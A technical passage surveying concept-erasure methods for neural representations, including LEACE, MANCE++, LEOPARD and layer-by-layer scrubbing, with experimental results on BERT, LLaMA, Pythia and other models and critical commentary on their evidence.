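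After LEACE, leakage averaged between 18 and 19 percentage points. The paper's own method, MANCE++, lowered it to 1.6 points with a limit of 1 point on the loss of accuracy on the control concept, and to about 0 with a limit of 3 points. These averages cover only the settings where MANCE++ stayed within the limit, which were 33 of the 39 for the 1-point limit and 37 for the 3-point limit.

MANCE++ starts with two closed-form steps, LEACE and then a projection that removes the two directions in which the classes' covariance matrices differ most. It then repeats a loop for 60 rounds:

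1. Train a nonlinear probe for the concept, with a fresh one every eight rounds.
2. For each vector, compute the direction that changes the probe's prediction fastest.
3. Find the vector's nearest neighbours among the original representations, and keep only the part of that direction that lies along the main ways the neighbours vary.
4. Reduce the vector's component along the resulting direction, moving it by at most a tenth of the average distance to its neighbours.

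The restriction in the third step is based on the hypothesis that natural representations lie near a curved, lower-dimensional surface, and that edits along this surface do less damage to other concepts. A version without the restriction left 6 to 10 points of leakage and exceeded the damage limit more often. It also used one step size for every vector, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of staying near the surface.

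The average leakage differed between concepts, here with up to 5 points of control loss allowed for MANCE++:

| Leakage (percentage points) | After LEACE | After both closed-form steps | After MANCE++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 13.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Safety | 22.2 | 11.5 | 0.2 |
| Gender | 20.4 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Avitan and colleagues describe sycophancy as already solved by linear methods. The INLP results fit that description, coming within a point of chance on most models, but the LEACE results do not. LEACE's leakage ranged from 0 on several models to 37 points on Mistral-7B, and nearly all the sycophancy information it left was in two directions of unequal variance. Gender was harder to remove because it is closely tied to profession, the control concept. MANCE++ brought gender to chance on 3 of the 13 models when a 1-point loss was allowed, and on 12 when 5 points were allowed.

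MANCE++ is also much slower. On one GPU, it took 475 seconds to erase gender from a 1.5-billion-parameter model's vectors, compared with 3.7 seconds for LEACE. Each new input adds to the time, because MANCE++ must find its neighbours among the original vectors before editing it.

The reported near-zero leakage is probably an underestimate. For each setting, Avitan and colleagues chose the round with the lowest leakage on the same test data they used to report it. Their probe trained for at most 200 steps, and many of its scores exactly equal the majority rate, which could mean the information was gone or the probe failed to learn. It also had only 7,200 training examples per setting, so an attacker with more data or a larger network might recover more. Avitan and colleagues present their results as measurements under a fixed protocol and don't guarantee that the concept is unrecoverable.

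### Other nonlinear erasers

In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), Saillenfest and Lemberger used a much larger set of about 260,000 training biographies, encoded by BERT. Their method, LEOPARD, learns an orthogonal projection that makes the whole distribution of vectors as similar as possible across classes. It measures similarity with a statistic that is zero only when the distributions are identical. Training did not fully equalise the class means, so they tried running a version of LEACE first, using EleutherAI's library, and got better results.

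A nonlinear probe predicted gender with 99.4% accuracy from the original vectors and 55.9% after LEACE and LEOPARD (chance was 53.5%). The projection kept 150 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and profession accuracy fell from 80.0% to 65.5%. Keeping only 50 dimensions lowered gender accuracy to 54.1%, but profession accuracy also fell to 54.1%. MANCE++ reduced profession accuracy by only 1.4 points on average, but it was tested on different models and the evidence of erasure was weaker.

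*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) uses an autoencoder to erase concepts. One network compresses each representation into a code, and another rebuilds the representation from the code and the concept label. A training penalty pushes the code to be statistically independent of the concept. The paper proves that if the code is fully independent of the concept and the reconstruction is perfect, no model of any kind can recover the concept from the code, and no other concept-free code computed from the representation alone retains more information about the representation.

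By definition, no predictor can recover a concept from a representation that is independent of it, so the proof adds the guarantee that everything else is preserved. The proof assumes that the concept is independent of all the other information in the representation. Gender and profession violate this assumption, and Simai and colleagues acknowledge that perfect erasure and perfect preservation are then incompatible. The proof also does not show that training reaches the ideal conditions. In Simai and colleagues' experiments on the biographies, the method still achieved a better trade-off between gender leakage and profession accuracy than Obliviator, an earlier nonlinear eraser that Avitan and colleagues also used as their strongest baseline.

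AI agents have also found nonlinear erasers. In 2026 d_model, a group that builds training environments for AI agents, asked language-model agents to invent erasure algorithms under the same experimental constraints as existing methods. According to its summary on the forum LessWrong, which gives no figures, the agents' algorithms beat LEACE against nonlinear probes with edits that were "just as surgical". Beating LEACE on leakage alone is not difficult, since projecting out two more directions halved the average leakage in the MANCE experiments. Doing so with equally little damage would be more notable, but that claim depends on how d_model measured damage.

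### The intractability conjecture

*LEACE* conjectures that general nonlinear erasure is intractable, meaning that no practical method can stop an arbitrary nonlinear model from recovering a concept without destroying other information, unless the method's designer knows in detail how the data arose. For example, a representation could contain the concept in encrypted form, which no ordinary probe would detect but anyone with the key could read. An eraser trained against probes would then have no signal for what to remove.

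The experiments with MANCE++ and LEOPARD don't refute the conjecture, which concerns every possible adversary, because each tested only a few small networks on particular datasets. They suggest that erasure is often easier on real representations than in the worst case, since small networks lost most of their ability to predict the concept while much of the other information survived. The theorem of Simai and colleagues is also compatible with the conjecture, because it assumes something about how the data arose and describes an ideal eraser without showing that anyone can reliably find one.

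## Erasing a concept at every layer of a language model

*Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) studied a language model that infers how expert its conversation partner is. A probe predicted the partner's expertise best at layer 8, but interventions changed the model's behaviour only from about layer 36. The study used one model and 28 base conversations. The result shows why a probe alone can't determine which information a model uses.

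Researchers first tested this by erasing a concept from one layer at a time. The library can also erase a concept from every layer, a procedure called concept scrubbing.

### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) introduced the one-layer test in *Amnesic Probing*. They used INLP to remove a linguistic property from the vector BERT computes for each word, then passed the result to BERT's word-prediction layer. If BERT then predicts fewer words correctly, the property may have mattered to its predictions.

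Any edit to the representations can lower accuracy, so the experiment includes two controls. One removes the same number of directions at random. The other restores the erased property by attaching a short vector for the correct label to each edited representation and retraining the later layers. If accuracy recovers, the missing property is enough to explain the drop.

Before any erasure, BERT predicted 94% of words correctly. The task was easy because the words were visible in its input. Erasing coarse part-of-speech tags, such as noun and verb, lowered accuracy to 62%, while the random control lowered it only to 90%. A probe could also detect the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, but erasing that information did not lower BERT's accuracy. Across six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate with the damage from erasure, though six data points are too few to detect anything but a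 very strong correlation.

INLP makes some of these results hard to interpret. It removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions to erase syntactic dependency labels, which mark roles such as subject and object. Accuracy fell to 7%, but removing 738 random directions also reduced it, to 12%. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) summarises later work holding that an intervention must remove the target property completely and avoid such collateral damage.

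### Repeating the test with LEACE

*LEACE* repeats the experiment with 18 coarse part-of-speech tags. Belrose and colleagues erased the tags from each layer of BERT, one layer at a time, let the remaining layers run as usual and measured how well the model predicted words. Their control was a random projection that removed 18 dimensions.

INLP removed 360 dimensions over 20 rounds, while LEACE removed 17 dimensions. After INLP, a classifier could still predict the tags better than by guessing the most common one. The damage from INLP peaked at layer 6, while the damage from LEACE stayed mild until layer 8 and peaked at layer 11. In the first version of the results, BERT appeared to improve after the random projection because a researcher had typed the unedited model's accuracy as 0.892 instead of 0.928. They later corrected the figure.

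Belrose and colleagues concluded that the effect of part of speech is concentrated in layer 11. Another explanation is that later layers rebuild what an early erasure removes. BERT has 12 layers, so few remain to rebuild the concept after an edit at layer 11. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) documents this kind of recovery. LEACE removed a measure of a galaxy's spatial extent after the model's first block, and the R² of a newly trained linear probe fell from 0.903 to about 0. One attention step later, a linear probe could read the measure almost as well as without the erasure.

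In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) ran the full test, with both controls, on three properties. The table shows BERT's word-prediction accuracy, which was 94.1% before any edit.

| Erased property | INLP | Random control for INLP | Mean projection | LEACE | Random control for LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
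| Dependency labels (41 classes) | 8.7% | 4.7% | 79.5% | 86.8% | 93.7% |
| Fine part of speech (45) | 14.6% | 4.9% | 65.4% | 71.0% | 94.0% |
| Coarse part of speech (12) | 73.0% | 90.2% | 86.9% | 90.2% | 94.0% |

For two of the three properties, INLP did less damage than its random control, so those results are not evidence that BERT uses the property. LEACE and mean projection did more damage than their controls every time. Restoring the correct labels after LEACE raised accuracy to about 97%, slightly above the unedited model, because the labels help predict the word. Restoring dependency labels after INLP raised accuracy only to 87%.

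Dobrzeniecka and colleagues call LEACE and mean projection highly comparable and recommend trying mean projection first because it takes less compute. That is reasonable for deciding whether a property matters at all, but the choice of method affects estimates of how much it matters. In a single run, mean projection reduced accuracy about twice as much as LEACE did for both dependency labels and coarse part of speech.

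### The scrubbing algorithm

Applying INLP at many layers does so much damage that, according to *LEACE*, it reduces a transformer's output to gibberish. LEACE makes smaller edits, so it can erase a concept throughout a network.

DetoxAI fits every eraser on the unedited model and then turns them all on together, which can leave some of the concept in place. Each active eraser changes the cross-covariance at later layers, so the concept may lie partly along directions that the later erasers don't remove.

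Scrubbing avoids this by fitting the erasers in order:

1. Convert the text into the vectors that enter the first layer.
2. Fit LEACE to these vectors and their concept labels.
3. Apply the eraser to the vectors immediately.
4. Run the layer on the edited vectors to get the inputs to the next layer.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the last layer, keeping every eraser.

Each eraser is fitted to the inputs its layer receives when all the earlier erasers are active. If a layer rebuilds the concept in linear form, the next eraser removes it again. Nonlinear information about the concept can still pass through, and later layers may be able to use it.

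The fastest version stores every token's vector after each layer, so that the next layer can start from there. This required up to 500 GB of memory or disk space in the 2023 experiments. Another version stores nothing and reruns the model from the beginning for each new eraser. In a model with 32 layers, this takes 496 passes through individual layers instead of 31.

### Preventing runaway activations

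In early scrubbing experiments, the vectors at certain layers of some models grew until the output was no longer a valid number. LEACE's oblique projection can lengthen a vector, unlike an orthogonal projection, and this growth can compound over many layers.

The fix compares the total variance of the vectors before and after the edit. Before, it is the trace of Σ_XX, meaning the sum of the matrix's diagonal entries. After, it is the trace of PΣ_XXPᵀ. If the second number is larger, a mixture replaces LEACE's matrix P:

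P′ = αP + (1 − α)P_SAL

Here P_SAL is the orthogonal projection that SAL uses, and α, found by solving a quadratic equation, makes the two variances equal. Both matrices send Σ_XZ to zero, so their mixture does too, and linear guardedness still holds. The mean squared change is never larger than SAL's. Belrose and colleagues report that this solved the problem in practice.

Substituting the LEACE formula for P into PΣ_XXPᵀ gives Σ_XX − SQS, and the trace of SQS can't be negative. With exact arithmetic, LEACE therefore never increases the total variance of the data used to fit it, and the check would never trigger. Rounding error probably causes the problem. Whitening divides by the spread of the data in each direction, so it magnifies tiny errors in directions where the representations barely vary. For the same reason, LEACE can also enlarge new inputs that differ from the fitting data in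 those directions, and a check on the fitting statistics would not catch that.

### Part of speech in LLaMA and Pythia

In 2023, Belrose and colleagues scrubbed part of speech from three of Meta's LLaMA models and four of EleutherAI's Pythia models. They fitted the erasers on about 4.2 million (2²²) tokens and evaluated the models on another set of the same size. They used spaCy, a language-processing library, to tag parts of speech automatically. The erasers edited the input to each transformer block just after the normalisation step.

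The table gives the loss in bits per byte, the average number of bits a model needs to encode each byte of text. Lower is better. The last column gives the loss of a predictor that uses only how common each token is, without any context.

| Model | Unedited | Random erasure | LEACE | SAL | Token frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
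| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Scrubbing with LEACE more than doubled every model's loss, while random erasure had little effect. Belrose and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the models rely heavily on linearly encoded part-of-speech information.

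SAL raised the loss much more than LEACE did, although both methods remove all linear information about the part-of-speech tags at each layer they edit. The best explanation for the extra 1.51 bits in LLaMA 7B is that SAL also damaged other useful information. Someone who used only SAL would therefore have overestimated how much the model depends on part of speech.

A model that had lost only part-of-speech information should still predict tokens at least as well as token frequencies alone, but three of the four Pythia models did worse than that after LEACE. Some of their loss probably comes from layers receiving inputs unlike any in training. The loss after LEACE therefore reflects both the removal of the concept and the disruption of the network.

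The random control doesn't separate these effects well, because it matches the number of directions removed but not the size of the edit. LLaMA 7B's vectors have 4,096 components, so fewer than 20 random directions account for less than half a percent of the variance on average. The directions that distinguish nouns from verbs may account for far more.

Belrose and colleagues wrote that scrubbing still needed much validation. They wanted to test it on concepts much narrower than part of speech, and to measure whether a scrubbed network's behaviour changes in the ways one would intuitively expect. If those tests succeeded, they hoped to build scrubbing into training, so that a network would learn without access to a concept. They did not know whether a network trained this way would encode the concept nonlinearly instead.

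### Using the scrubbing code

The scrubbing code supports only the two model families in this experiment, one of which is GPT-NeoX, the architecture Pythia uses. According to the README on PyPI, each family in Hugging Face's model library needed its own implementation. These implementations are in the concept_erasure.scrubbing submodule, and the repository includes the scripts that produced the part-of-speech tags.

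LeaceFitter and LeaceEraser work on vectors from any model, so users can apply them to other architectures if they write the surrounding code. That code must run the model one layer at a time, with the correct attention masks and position information, and choose where in each layer to edit. It must also match every token with a label. For part of speech, this means giving each fragment of a word the whole word's tag. After fitting, the code must attach the erasers to the model so that they run on every later input. A careful user would also train new probes on held-out text at several layers to check that the concept has not returned.

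### Narrower concepts and changes in behaviour

Kumon and Yanaka (2025), in *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, ran the kind of test that Belrose and colleagues had asked for. They trained a small Transformer (three encoder and three decoder layers) to translate artificial English sentences into Japanese. In the training sentences, phrases such as "on the table" described only direct objects. The test sentences put them in new positions, such as after the indirect object in "gave the girl in the room a hat".

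The full model translated 47% of these sentences exactly right. Kumon and Yanaka then found a subnetwork (the same model with some of its weights switched off) that scored 91%. Scrubbing all information about where phrases begin and end reduced the subnetwork's accuracy to almost zero, while scrubbing only the boundaries involved in describing indirect objects lowered it much less. They concluded that the subnetwork relies partly on syntax and partly on a shortcut that doesn't need it.

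The edits were fairly selective. The encoder's vectors still supported word-by-word translation, which needs no syntax, and the largest drop in accuracy was from 88.0% to 81.2%. The evidence that the erasures were complete is weaker. In nearly every setting, a linear probe did not label a single sentence entirely correctly, but a probe that made one mistake per sentence would also score zero on this measure. Nonlinear traces of the narrow concept, rather than a shortcut, could also explain the accuracy that survived.

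In *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, Billa (2026) used the library to test whether models that accept speech turn it into text internally before answering. Billa applied erasers at nine layers at once in two of these models, Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio. The main eraser targeted the first word of each recording, as a stand-in for the transcript. The table shows accuracy on sorting news into four topics and on judging whether a film review is positive.

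| Erased information | Directions | Ultravox, topic | Ultravox, review | Qwen2-Audio, topic | Qwen2-Audio, review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 82.9% | 86.1% | 80.6% | 83.0% |
| First word | 159 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Letter counts | 48 | 5.9% | 19.4% | 20.1% | 35.5% |
| Pitch and energy | 2 | 70.0% | 70.4% | 75.1% | 79.1% |
| Random | 159 | 78.9% | 84.6% | 74.0% | 79.5% |

Billa concludes that both models need their internal text representations. The collapse is consistent with that, but the scores are too low to be clean evidence. A model that had lost only the transcript could still guess, and would get about 25% of topics and 50% of reviews right, so a score of zero suggests that the models stopped giving usable answers. The random control also rules out little. Erasing the two pitch and energy directions lowered Ultravox's topic score by 12.9 points, compared with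 4.0 for 159 random directions, although a news story's topic hardly depends on the speaker's pitch.

Billa also had to turn off the eraser's constant term, which depends on the average vector in the fitting data. That data came from audio, and the models collapsed when the erasers were applied to the text tokens in their answers. Anyone who scrubs a model that generates text should therefore fit the erasers on the kinds of tokens it will generate as well as those it will read.

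Some studies use only part of LEACE's method under its name. *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) tests models of brain recordings with a "LEACE-style" eraser that skips whitening. This makes it an orthogonal projection like SAL, so it can remove more than LEACE would. The study counts a property as used only if erasing it lowers performance more than a random erasure does and the drop is statistically significant.

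ESM-2 is a language model that predicts the amino acids in a protein. In a small experiment, a commenter on d_model's LessWrong post, *discovering concept editing algorithms with llm agents*, tested whether it uses secondary structure, meaning local shapes such as helices and strands. The commenter first removed the differences between class means, then applied an edit inspired by QLEACE, which lowered the likelihood of the correct amino acid by 2%. The commenter took this as evidence that ESM-2 uses the shape of each class's distribution, not only its mean. The comment mentions no random control, and an unrelated edit of the same size might cause such a small drop.
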